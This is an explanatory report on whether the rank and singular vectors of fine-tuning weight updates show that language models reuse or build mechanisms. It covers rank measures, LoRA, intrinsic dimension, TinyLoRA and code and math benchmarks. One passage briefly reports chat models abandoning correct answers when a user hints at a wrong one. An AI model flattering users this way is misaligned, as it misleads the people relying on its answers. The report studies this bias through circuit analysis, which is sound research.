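# What the rank and singular vectors of a fine-tuning update reveal about new mechanisms in language models

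## Weight updates, singular vectors and the several meanings of rank

A large language model computes mostly by multiplying vectors by matrices. Each layer of the model holds several of these weight matrices, and their entries (the weights) store what the model has learned. Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model starts from random weights and learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large general corpus. Fine-tuning continues the training on something narrower: worked mathematics problems, say, or code, or examples of an assistant answering questions. In full fine-tuning every weight may change. Subtracting the pretrained matrix W₀ from the matrix at the end of fine-tuning gives the weight update:

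$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_0$$

A model has one update per weight matrix. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) measures 168 of these updates in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model with about half a billion weights.

Fine-tuned models often do well at tasks their base models did badly. Fine-tuning may have activated or strengthened mechanisms the base model already had, or it may have built new ones. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) gives one reason the difference matters: if fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing mechanisms, then taking care with the base model lowers the risk that later fine-tuning will introduce dangerous behaviour.

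ΔW is an attractive place to look for an answer because anyone with both sets of weights can compute it without choosing a behaviour to test or running the model. It is much less obvious whether ΔW alone is enough to distinguish the two explanations.

### Splitting a matrix into directions

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

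Each piece has an input vector vᵢ, an output vector uᵢ and a strength σᵢ, called the singular value. Given a vector x, the piece multiplies the component of x along vᵢ by σᵢ and outputs that amount of uᵢ. The input vectors are at right angles to one another, and so are the output vectors. By convention, σ₁ is the largest singular value. The number of pieces, n, equals the smaller dimension of the matrix, so a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 4,096 pieces, some possibly with strength zero. The list of singular values is the spectrum of the matrix.

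Fine-tuning changes a layer's response to an input x by ΔWx. If ΔW has a single nonzero piece, the output can shift along only one direction, by an amount that depends on one feature of the input. With five hundred pieces, five hundred independent features can each shift the output in a different direction. Intuitively, strengthening an existing mechanism should take few pieces and building a new one should take many, which is why rank can look like evidence of a new mechanism.

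### LoRA fixes the rank in advance

Much fine-tuning never allows a high-rank update in the first place. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes W₀ and trains two thin matrices B and A instead. Together the trained pair is an adapter, and the layer then uses

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

For a d by k weight matrix, B is d by r and A is r by k, so their product BA is also d by k and has rank at most r. Training starts with random Gaussian values in A and zeros in B, so BA starts at zero and the model is initially identical to the pretrained model.

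A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At r = 16, B and A have 65,536 numbers each, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the original count.

The factor α/r scales the update without changing its rank. Hu and colleagues set α to the first r they tried and did not tune it, because with the Adam optimiser, tuning α is roughly equivalent to tuning the learning rate. But *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) reports that a rank-256 adapter trained on code did much better with α = 512 than with 256 or 32 at every learning rate tried, and it recommends α = 2r. The engineer also chooses which matrices to adapt, and the update to any other matrix is exactly zero. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, but current practice is to adapt all the main matrices in each layer.

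So the rank of a LoRA update mostly reflects a setting chosen before training. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the change in weights during adaptation has a low "intrinsic rank", drawing on earlier work on intrinsic dimension (how few trainable numbers a task needs). Because LoRA forces the update to be low-rank, getting a low-rank matrix doesn't test this hypothesis. A LoRA run can only show that such a matrix was enough for the task. To learn what rank an update reaches without this constraint, researchers have to look at full fine-tuning.

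### Reuse and construction as results of interventions

In this report, a mechanism is a set of model components whose joint computation causes a behaviour. Researchers test for causation by intervening on those components, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two standard tests. A component is necessary if removing it (ablation) makes the behaviour disappear. It is sufficient if the behaviour appears when researchers copy the component's activity from a run that contains the relevant information into a run that lacks it (patching).

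Fine-tuning reuses a mechanism when the tuned model's behaviour depends on components that did the same job before, and training only redirected or reweighted them. It constructs a mechanism when the tuned model's behaviour depends on a joint computation that the original model lacked. These definitions yield predictions that experiments can falsify.

If fine-tuning reused a mechanism, the components found in the base model should also produce the behaviour in the tuned one. Prakash and colleagues tested this on a task in which a model reads which object is in which box and must then name the contents of one box. In the base model, Llama-7B, they found 72 attention heads (units that move information between positions in the text) that reproduced the model's full accuracy on their own. They then took an existing version of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic with LoRA, kept the same 72 heads,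 and replaced the output of every other head with its average. The full tuned model scored 0.82, the 72 heads alone scored 0.73, and random sets of 72 heads scored about zero. They also ran both models on the same input and copied head outputs from the tuned model into the base model. Copying the outputs of just one group, the heads that fetch the answer, raised the base model's accuracy to the tuned model's level.

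That is strong evidence of reuse, though even here training added heads to the circuit. When Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic-tuned models afresh, they found circuits of 175 heads, roughly the old set plus many more. The extra heads did the same jobs as the old ones, so the researchers call this enhancement.

If training instead built a mechanism inside certain components, restoring the old weights in those components should undo the behaviour. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, tested this on the tendency of chat models to abandon a correct answer when the user hints at a wrong one. They copied the base model's query and output weights for the responsible heads into the tuned model, and the tendency barely changed. They rightly caution that a restored head still receives its inputs from the tuned model's other layers. The result rules out those weights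 as the source of the difference between the two models, but the difference could come from elsewhere in the network.

Any such verdict depends on what is counted, which checkpoint is the starting point, and how ablations are interpreted. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, fine-tuned models on arithmetic tasks they had initially done badly, and compared the circuits before and after. The components stayed largely the same, while the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did. Someone who counts components would call that reuse, but Wang and colleagues count connections and write of new circuits. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, use "pre-existing" to mean present in an instruction-tuned checkpoint, which an earlier round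 of fine-tuning had already altered. Ablation can also mislead, because later components partly compensate for a missing one. For this reason, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) separates causal relevance (changing the component changes the behaviour) from causal role (what operation the component performs), and an effect of ablation establishes only relevance.

All of these tests run the model on chosen inputs. ΔW contains no inputs, and if fine-tuning reuses an existing mechanism, most of that mechanism is in W₀. Any argument for interpreting ΔW directly has to address both problems.

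### One matrix, six ranks

The exact rank of a matrix is its number of nonzero singular values. This number is nearly useless for updates from full fine-tuning. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024) note in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* that a tiny perturbation can change it, and training perturbs almost everything slightly. As Altaf observes, real updates have full rank in the strict sense, regardless of what the model learned.

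Researchers therefore use softer measures. Most of these begin by turning the singular values into shares, and there are two ways to do so:

$$q_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

The share pᵢ uses squares (researchers call σᵢ² the energy of a direction), which favours the strong directions.

If a matrix has 100 singular values, one equal to 10 and the rest equal to 1, the values sum to 109 and their squares sum to 199. The strongest direction therefore accounts for 9% of the sum of the singular values but 50% of the energy, which is the sum of their squares.

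| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | number of nonzero σᵢ | 100 |
| Threshold count | number of σᵢ that are at least 1% of σ₁ | 100 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ) | about 88 |
| 90% energy rank | smallest k with p₁ + … + pₖ ≥ 0.9 | 81 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σ pᵢ² | about 3.9 |
| Stable rank | Σ σᵢ² / σ₁² = 1 / p₁ | about 2.0 |

The threshold count uses the largest singular value only to set the threshold, here 0.1, and counts every direction above it equally. The choice of threshold is arbitrary, and it can change the result sharply. For this matrix, any cut-off above 10% of the largest value reduces the count from 100 to 1. Some studies use an absolute threshold, which also makes the count depend on scale. *HyperAdapt* (2025) counts the singular values of ΔW that are at least 0.01. Dividing the example matrix by 200 reduces its singular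 values to 0.05 and 0.005, so this count also falls to 1, although the shape of the spectrum is unchanged.

*The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) introduced the entropy measure for signal processing. Entropy is highest when all shares are equal, so the effective rank equals the exact rank for a flat spectrum and falls towards 1 as a single direction dominates. The shares are computed from the singular values without squaring them, so the 10 in the example counts only ten times as much as each 1, and the many weak directions keep the effective rank at 88.

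The 90% energy rank uses squared singular values, but it is still high, at 81. The strongest direction supplies 100 of the 179.1 units needed, and the remaining 79.1 require eighty more directions because each direction in the tail adds only one unit.

The strongest direction dominates the participation ratio because the formula squares the energy shares, which are already based on squared singular values. Each singular value therefore enters to the fourth power, and the 10 contributes 10,000 of the total 10,099. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the ratio as a softer lower bound on rank. It equals n when n values are equal and the rest are zero, and it falls below n if one of those n values shrinks. Stable rank gives the strongest direction the most weight, since it divides the total energy by that direction's energy.

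Stable rank is robust to small perturbations, as Ipsen and Saibaba explain. But while the exact rank of a sum of two matrices never exceeds the sum of their ranks, the stable rank of a sum can exceed the sum of their stable ranks. In the example, adding a rank-one matrix that lowers the 10 to 1 makes all hundred singular values equal, which raises the stable rank from about 2 to 100. Adding up the stable ranks of successive rounds of fine-tuning therefore doesn't show how many directions they used in total.

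Altaf puts several of these measures into one family, the Rényi ranks of order s:

$$R_s = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,s}\Big)^{1/(1-s)}$$

Order 0 gives the exact rank, order 2 gives the participation ratio, and the limit of infinite order gives the stable rank. Higher orders give more weight to the top directions. For any matrix, R never increases as s rises, so we can't infer anything about training from a stable rank below the participation ratio.

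"Effective rank" usually means the entropy measure, but *Behemoth* (2026) uses the term for the number of directions that capture 95% of ΔW, and *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) uses it for the participation ratio of a weight matrix. Ipsen and Saibaba list it as another name for stable rank. The entropy measure also has two forms. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) computes it from eigenvalues. When those are the squares of a matrix's singular values, the shares are pᵢ rather than qᵢ, which reduces the example matrix's effective rank from 88 to about 20.

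The measures differ as widely for a real update as they do for the toy matrix. Altaf fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B on instruction-following examples, then averaged each measure over the model's matrices as a percentage of the highest possible rank. The threshold count was 97%, the effective rank 82%, the 90% energy rank 54%, the participation ratio 38% and the stable rank 10%. This update could accurately be described as nearly full-rank or as strongly concentrated, because it has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. Judging whether any of these figures is unusual requires a noise baseline, the value a random matrix of the same shape would give. When two papers disagree about whether fine-tuning is low-rank, they may have computed different quantities, so that is the first thing to check.

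### Three objects that are easy to confuse

Studies also differ in which matrix they analyze. They can report the spectrum of the weight matrix W before and after training, the spectrum of the update ΔW, or the overlap between the singular vectors of the pretrained matrix W₀ and those of the tuned matrix. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) measures that overlap by the cosine similarity between each leading singular vector of the tuned matrix and every singular vector of the pretrained one. The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

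The spectrum of W is the least sensitive of these. By Weyl's inequality, no singular value of W₀ + ΔW differs from the corresponding value of W₀ by more than the largest singular value of ΔW. If the update is small relative to the weights, the large singular values hardly change, whatever the update does to the model. After Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on code, one attention matrix had almost the same spectrum as before, even though the difference between the old and new matrices was high-rank.

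Three invented updates show how freely the objects can come apart.

If training multiplies every weight in a full-rank matrix W₀ by 1.1, the update ΔW is 0.1W₀. This update has the highest possible rank, but it introduces no new directions because the matrix's singular vectors don't change.

Suppose training rotates the outputs of the matrix W. Its singular values stay the same, and so does every measure of its rank. But the output vectors have all turned, and ΔW can have full rank.

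Last, suppose training adds a single strong piece whose input and output vectors are unlike any of the leading vectors of W₀. The update has rank one, the lowest possible for a nonzero update, and the tuned matrix gains a leading direction that the pretrained matrix did not have. Shuttleworth and colleagues call this an intruder dimension.

Rank and novelty are therefore separate properties of an update, and a high value of one does not imply a high value of the other. Rank measures also depend only on the singular values, so two updates with the same singular values get the same score even if they respond to different inputs and push the outputs in different directions. One could amplify an old circuit while the other assembles a new one. Linear algebra alone does not show that a high-rank update built a new mechanism or that a low-rank update reused an old one. Either inference relies on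 the empirical assumption that training spreads its changes over more directions when it builds mechanisms than when it redirects existing ones.

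## Why small updates suggest that fine-tuning reuses existing mechanisms

The main argument for reuse rests on experiments that deliberately make the update as small as possible. Researchers have improved language models on real tasks by training a few hundred numbers, and in one case thirteen. It is hard to see how so few numbers could specify a new mechanism, so the natural explanation is that they adjust mechanisms the base model already has.

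### Training along random directions

*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to find out how few numbers are needed to solve a task. Its first example is a toy problem with 1,000 numbers, in which the first hundred must sum to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. These are ten constraints, so from any solution one can move in 990 independent directions and still have a solution. The intrinsic dimension of the problem is the number of remaining directions, 10.

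Nobody can read off the constraints on a neural network in this way, so Li and colleagues measure the dimension by training. They list all D weights of the network in one long vector θ and write it as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P z$$

Here θ₀ holds the starting weights, P is a D by d matrix of random numbers, and z is a short vector of d numbers. Training adjusts only z, which starts at zero so that the network is initially unchanged. Each entry of z moves all the weights together along one random direction, chosen without regard to the task. The researchers repeat the training with increasing values of d until the network performs well enough, and the smallest d that succeeds is the measured intrinsic dimension.

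Li and colleagues counted a network as performing well enough if it reached 90% of the fully trained network's performance. They chose this threshold because, when they required performance indistinguishable from full training, the number of trainable values needed varied widely with tiny changes in accuracy. By the 90% standard, a network of 199,210 weights that classifies handwritten digits needs about 750 trainable values.

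### Pretraining lowers the dimension

Li and colleagues started from random weights. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, set θ₀ to pretrained weights instead, so that z encodes everything fine-tuning adds. They kept the 90% criterion but used a structured random transform to avoid storing P, which at d = 1,000 would take 1.42 terabytes for RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 language model with 355 million weights.

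They also tried a variant that gives each layer its own trained scale:

$$\theta_i = \theta_{0,i} + \lambda_i\,(Pz)_i$$

The index i stands for the layer. The scales λᵢ count towards the total d, so a model with m layers has d − m numbers left for z. The scales let training concentrate the change in the layers that matter most for the task.

On MRPC, where the model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases, RoBERTa-Large reached the threshold with 207 numbers using the layer scales and 322 without them. On a similar task with about a hundred times as many training examples, it needed 774 with or without them.

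The change in intrinsic dimension during pretraining is stronger evidence for reuse than a low value alone, which would be weak evidence. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. It kept falling, although pretraining never used the tasks' data. Checkpoints with lower dimensions also tended to reach higher accuracy, so fine-tuning needed fewer trainable parameters to meet a higher accuracy threshold. We would expect this if pretraining was gradually building the mechanisms that fine-tuning then used.

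Larger pretrained models also had a lower intrinsic dimension on MRPC, meaning that fine-tuning them required adjusting fewer numbers. This comparison is weaker evidence because the models also differed in how they were pretrained. But among 20 digit classifiers that started from random weights, Li and colleagues found that a 24-fold difference in the number of weights changed the intrinsic dimension by a factor of only 1.33. This suggests that size helps language models mainly through what they learn in pretraining.

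### From few numbers to few directions

LoRA's low-rank hypothesis extends these results by analogy. If fine-tuning needs only a few numbers, the update to each weight matrix may need only a few directions. Hu and colleagues tested this on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights.

Hu and colleagues adapted the query and value matrices, two of the four matrices in each attention layer. On WikiSQL, where the model turns questions into database queries, rank-1 updates scored 73.4%, rank-64 updates 73.5% and full fine-tuning 73.8%. On MultiNLI, where the model judges the logical relation between two sentences, rank 1 scored 91.3% and rank 64 scored 91.4%, both above full fine-tuning at 89.5%. The strongest directions of the rank-8 and rank-64 adapters largely overlapped, while their other directions overlapped little. They suggest that these other directions may be mostly noise accumulated during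 training.

They then compared the update with the pretrained matrix W, using the query matrix in the 48th of GPT-3's 96 layers. They took the singular vectors of ΔW, with the output vectors in U and the input vectors in V, and computed UᵀWV. This is the part of W that acts between the same directions as the update. They measured its size by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. For a rank-4 update, the results were:

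| Directions used for U and V | Size of W between them |
|---|---|
| W's own top four | 21.67 |
| The four directions of ΔW | 0.32 |
| Four random directions | 0.02 |

The pretrained weight matrix W acts 16 times more strongly along the update's directions than along random ones, but far less strongly than along its own top directions. The update has a norm of 6.91, while W projected onto the update's directions has a norm of 0.32. Hu and colleagues call the ratio of these norms, about 21.6 (they report 21.5), the amplification factor. They conclude that fine-tuning amplifies features that the model learned but did not emphasise during pretraining.

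A large factor is as compatible with a new direction as with an amplified old one, because a direction completely absent from W would make the denominator zero and the factor infinite. The evidence for reuse is the gap between 0.32 and 0.02, which comes from a single matrix in a single layer. The factor also depends on the adapter's rank, falling from 21.5 at rank 4 to about 1.9 (3.57 divided by 1.90) at rank 64. Hu and colleagues take this drop as further evidence that the task needs only a few directions. It also means that 21.5 is a property of the rank-4 adapter and not a general measure of how much the task amplifies W.

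### Thirteen trained numbers

Even at rank 1, LoRA trains millions of numbers in a large model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, designed a version called TinyLoRA that can go down to one:

$$\Delta W = U\,\Sigma\,R\,V^{\top}, \qquad R = v_1 P_1 + \dots + v_u P_u$$

In this formula, U, Σ and V hold the top r singular vectors and singular values of the pretrained matrix, and Morris and colleagues use r = 2. Each Pᵢ is a fixed random 2 by 2 matrix. Training adjusts only the coefficients vᵢ, and many weight matrices share the same coefficients, which further reduces the number of trained parameters. TinyLoRA can therefore only recombine the two strongest directions that each matrix already has.

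Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion weights, on a set of math word problems called GSM8K. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. The model scored 91% with 13 trained parameters (26 bytes in total) and 95% with 120.

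The model could already solve most of these problems before the update, though the paper gives two different starting scores. The starting score in the text is 76%, which makes the gain 15 points. In the table for the harder benchmarks, whose baselines come from an earlier study, it is 88.2%, which makes the gain less than 4 points.

The harder benchmarks leave more room for improvement. For these, Morris and colleagues trained on difficult competition-style problems and compared small updates with full fine-tuning. The scores are percentages:

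| Benchmark | Untrained | 13 numbers | 196 numbers | All 7.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| MATH-500 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 78.2 |
| Minerva Math | 25.7 | 27.1 | 37.1 | 38.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 36.3 | 38.8 | 40.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Average | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 55.2 |

On average, 13 numbers recovered about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and 196 numbers recovered 87%. On Minerva Math, however, the 13 numbers recovered only 1.4 of the 12.9 points gained from full fine-tuning.

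Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce written solutions, did much worse at these sizes. On GSM8K it reached 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues report that it needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. They attribute this to what the model has to store under each method. A correct-or-incorrect reward provides at most one bit per attempted solution, all of it about success. A written solution also contains wording, layout and incidental choices, which supervised training pushes the model to reproduce.

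If that is right, the same improvement on the same base model can come with updates of very different sizes, and a large update doesn't show that training built a new mechanism. But the explanation is uncertain. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained small TinyLoRA updates by on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own solutions and a stronger teacher model gives feedback on every token (a word or part of a word). This feedback is much richer than a single reward, yet on mathematics it produced 10% higher rewards than direct reinforcement learning after the same number of steps. As Morris and colleagues also suggest, the important difference may be whether the model learns from its own solutions or from solutions from another source.

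### How much 26 bytes can hold

Anyone who has the base model and the TinyLoRA code, including its random matrices, can reconstruct the tuned model exactly from the 26-byte update. Everything that distinguishes the tuned model from the base model therefore fits into 208 bits. A procedure for solving word problems, written from scratch as network weights, would surely take far more, so most of the skill must already have been in the base model.

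The instruction "show every step of working" takes up 26 bytes as plain text. If adding it to a prompt raised a model's score, nobody would conclude that it had built a new mechanism. Morris and colleagues similarly propose that the model may already have the knowledge and that training may only change its style, for instance by making its answers longer. They did not test this by intervening on the model's components.

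There is also evidence that a network needs more trained values when it has more to store. When Li and colleagues shuffled the labels on 50,000 digit images, so that the network could only memorise them, the intrinsic dimension rose from 750 to 190,000.

Zhu and colleagues make part of the argument rigorous. They prove a lower limit on a tuned model's accuracy on new problems of the same kind. It equals the accuracy on the training problems minus a penalty, whose main term is

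$$\sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2}{2m}}$$

where C is the size of the update in bits and m is the number of training problems. For 208 bits and the 7,500 training problems in GSM8K, this comes to about 10 percentage points. Intuitively, so small an update has no room to memorise thousands of answers, so a high training score must reflect something general.

But that general thing could be an old mechanism or a compact new one, and the theorem applies equally to both. Zhu and colleagues compressed updates for Qwen3.5-4B in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, and kept 84–97% of the accuracy of the LoRA-trained teachers. The guaranteed accuracy was above the base model's in all four areas, which they describe as giving the model new capabilities, the opposite of the reuse interpretation. But they measured accuracy, which reusing existing mechanisms can also raise.

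I think the information argument establishes that most of the information was already in the base model, but it doesn't quite establish reuse. Suppose a base model has one component that extracts numbers from a text and another that adds whatever numbers it receives, but the first writes its output along a direction that the second does not read. A single rank-one change could connect them. If both directions are already singular vectors of pretrained matrices, specifying that change takes very few bits. Yet the connected pair performs a joint computation that the base model lacked, which is construction by the definition used here. TinyLoRA has little room for such a precise change because it mixes only two directions per matrix through random coefficients. In general, however, the size of an update limits how much information training added, and existing parts can start working together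 in a new way with little added information.

### Intrinsic dimension is not matrix rank

Li's method and LoRA both make updates small, but in different senses. When Li's method trains only one number (d = 1), the update to each weight matrix is that number times a fixed random matrix, which generally has full rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with independent Gaussian entries, the rank is 4,096 and the stable rank is about 1,024. An update with intrinsic dimension 1 can therefore be high-rank by both measures. LoRA instead trains many numbers but restricts each matrix's update to a few directions.

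| Update | Trained numbers | Rank of each matrix's update |
|---|---|---|
| Random projection, RoBERTa-Large on MRPC | 207 | generally full |
| Rank-1 LoRA, query and value matrices of GPT-3 | 4.7 million | 1 |
| TinyLoRA, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13 | at most 2 |

In *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) define the intrinsic dimension of a task as the smallest d at which a random d-dimensional plane meets, with probability one, the set of all weight settings that solve the task. They prove that reordering the weights leaves this number unchanged. Reordering the entries of a matrix can completely change its rank and singular vectors, so the intrinsic dimension of a task carries no information about either.

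The results of Aghajanyan and colleagues are evidence that fine-tuning needs little information, but not that its updates have low rank. Support for Hu and colleagues' low-rank hypothesis therefore has to come from the rank-1 experiments.

The two kinds of small update also change W in different directions. Hu and colleagues found that the LoRA update lay mostly outside the top directions of W, while TinyLoRA confines the update to the top two and also works. Either result could count as reuse, which suggests that the location of a successful small update is better evidence about the method than about the mechanism involved.

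### What a small sufficient update leaves open

Low intrinsic dimension also occurs in networks that start from random weights and so must acquire their mechanisms during training. Li and colleagues' digit classifiers could be trained by adjusting only 750 numbers. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports that networks for a physics problem matched the loss of full training with only ten. A low dimension may simply mean that a task has many solutions. The fall in dimension during pretraining is therefore better evidence for reuse, although pretraining could also lower the dimension by supplying useful components that make new mechanisms easier to build.

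A small update can meet the 90% criterion and still miss much of the improvement from full fine-tuning. On a two-way classification task where guessing scores 50% and full fine-tuning scores 90%, the threshold is 81%. That is 31 of the 40 points that training added, so more than a fifth of the improvement can be missing. With a strong base model, the criterion becomes meaningless. In the harder-benchmark table above, full fine-tuning scores 91.7% on GSM8K, so the threshold would be 82.5%. The model already scores 88.2% before fine-tuning, so the task's intrinsic dimension would be zero. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the share of the improvement that a small update recovers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an update of 196 numbers recovered only 29% of the average gain from full fine-tuning. If training builds new mechanisms, they could well account for some of the improvement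 that small updates miss.

The results also depend heavily on the model. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) tested TinyLoRA on ten models from four families. Training four numbers with reinforcement learning raised the Qwen2.5-7B base model's MATH-500 score by 6.9 points, while training up to four changed the scores of Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by at most 1.9 points. A gradient-free search method raised Qwen's gain to 10.3 points but did no better than reinforcement learning on the other three, so a poor optimiser probably doesn't explain their small changes. Morris and colleagues also found Qwen far more responsive than Llama, and note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. This difference between models fits the reuse interpretation, since a tiny update should work only where the base model is already close to being able to do the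 task. But it also means that the most striking evidence comes from one model family.

Kulkarni and colleagues found small gains on the Instruct version that Morris and colleagues used. Even ordinary LoRA added only 2.9 points on MATH-500, compared with 13.6 points for full fine-tuning in the table above. The two gains are not directly comparable, because Kulkarni and colleagues capped solutions at 1,024 tokens in training, while Morris and colleagues allowed 3,072.

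Even where a tiny update suffices, full fine-tuning of the same model might reach the same score by building something new, because nothing forces it to find the smallest solution. We also can't infer much about a task that needs millions of trained parameters from one that needs 13. Most of the early evidence came from classifying sentences and sentence pairs, and a pretrained language model might already compute nearly everything those tasks require. Hu and colleagues warned against generalising from such tasks, writing that if a new task were in a language absent from pretraining, retraining the whole model could certainly outperform LoRA at a small rank. Biderman and colleagues later found that low-rank LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on code and mathematics.

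## Why code and mathematics suggest that fine-tuning builds new mechanisms

If fine-tuning only redirects mechanisms a model already has, a small adapter should do nearly as well as full fine-tuning. In 2024, Biderman and colleagues found that small adapters did worse than full fine-tuning when they trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics. The full updates to the same model also had high rank. Together, these findings are the best evidence from update rank that training can build something the base model lacked.

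### Code and mathematics at ranks 16, 64 and 256

Biderman and colleagues trained models on four datasets. Two were raw text, one of Python code (StarCoder-Python) and one of mathematical web pages (OpenWebMath), and the models trained on up to 20 billion tokens of each. OpenWebMath holds 14.7 billion tokens, so the longest runs repeated some pages. Training on such text is called continued pretraining because the model keeps predicting the next token as before, but only in one domain. The other two datasets were instruction-tuning sets of questions and answers, which are much smaller and much closer to the tests. They contained 73 million tokens of programming exercises (Magicoder-Evol-Instruct-110K) and 103 million tokens of mathematics problems (MetaMathQA), and the models went through them up to 16 times.

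On each dataset the researchers compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, adapting every main matrix in each layer. They tested code on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with automatic checks, and mathematics on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. They report sweeping the learning rate for each method, although the sweeps they published cover only instruction tuning. After 20 billion tokens of raw text, or four passes through the instruction data, the scores in percent were:

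| Training | Test | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | HumanEval | 16.2 | 19.6 | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | GSM8K | 15.8 | 16.3 | 20.2 | 29.3 |
| Code, instruction tuning | HumanEval | 35.8 | 41.7 | 49.8 | 47.0 |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | GSM8K | 58.0 | 62.4 | 62.5 | 64.2 |

In continued pretraining, no LoRA adapter matched full fine-tuning. On code, a rank-256 adapter needed 20 billion tokens to score roughly what full fine-tuning scored with 4 billion (21.8%). On mathematics, the best LoRA score at any point was 20.3%. In instruction tuning, rank 256 nearly matched full fine-tuning when each method was trained for its best length, scoring 49.8% on code against 49.7% for full fine-tuning, and 63.4% on mathematics against 64.2%.

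The results for mathematical web pages are the hardest to reconcile with the view that fine-tuning reuses existing mechanisms. Llama-2-7B scores 14.5% on GSM8K before this training. Full fine-tuning doubled that score, while the rank-16 adapter raised it by about one point. The adapter had 40 million trainable parameters, whereas TinyLoRA improved a different model with only 13. If Llama-2-7B already had the skill and only needed adjusting, 40 million parameters should have been enough.

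The gap in mathematics is also more reliable statistically, because it amounts to about 120 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, while the 3.9-point gap in code amounts to about six HumanEval problems.

Full fine-tuning on code also made the model forget more of its other abilities. Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting by the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. After 20 billion tokens of code, the average was 54.5% for full fine-tuning and 61.7% for LoRA at rank 256. After training on mathematical web pages, the scores were nearly equal, at 61.8% and 61.6%, even though full fine-tuning had learned far more. Shuttleworth and colleagues later looked for intruder dimensions in the same checkpoints.

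### The rank of the full updates

Biderman and colleagues computed the 90% energy rank of the updates from the code run to see whether a low-rank adapter could have approximated full fine-tuning. Even at the earliest checkpoint, after 0.25 billion tokens, the ranks were 10 to 100 times those of typical LoRA adapters, and they kept rising during training. They were higher in the MLP layers, which process each position of the text separately, than in the attention layers, and higher in the middle of the network than in its first and last layers.

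This looks like what we would expect if fine-tuning builds new mechanisms. A model that keeps learning new things should keep using new directions, and it should use more of them in the parts of the network that contain most of its weights.

This measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The update to one 4,096 by 4,096 query matrix needed roughly 2,000 directions to hold 90% of its energy, but so did the pretrained and tuned matrices. Biderman and colleagues point out that such spectra are not extraordinary, since adding a little Gaussian noise to a matrix gives similar ones. Their point is supported by the fact that a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of independent Gaussian entries has a 90% energy rank of about 2,090. An update with a rank near 2,000 could therefore contain a great deal of structure or almost none. The rise in rank during training doesn't settle which, because a few strong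 directions may dominate at first while small random changes accumulate. Altaf's later measurements against a noise baseline address this problem.

Biderman and colleagues also caution that full fine-tuning may miss a low-rank solution that exists, and that reconstructing a weight matrix may take more directions than doing the task. They analysed only continued pretraining, so the spectra are not evidence about instruction tuning, where rank 256 nearly closed the gap.

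The spectra and the scores have to be read together, because the spectra alone can't show that the extra directions did anything useful. LoRA scored worse when it was confined to few directions.

### From needing more rank to building something new

Biderman and colleagues suggest that the high rank of the updates may explain the gap in scores, but they make no claim about mechanisms. The view that fine-tuning builds new mechanisms rests on the further assumption that a task which needs many directions also needs a new mechanism.

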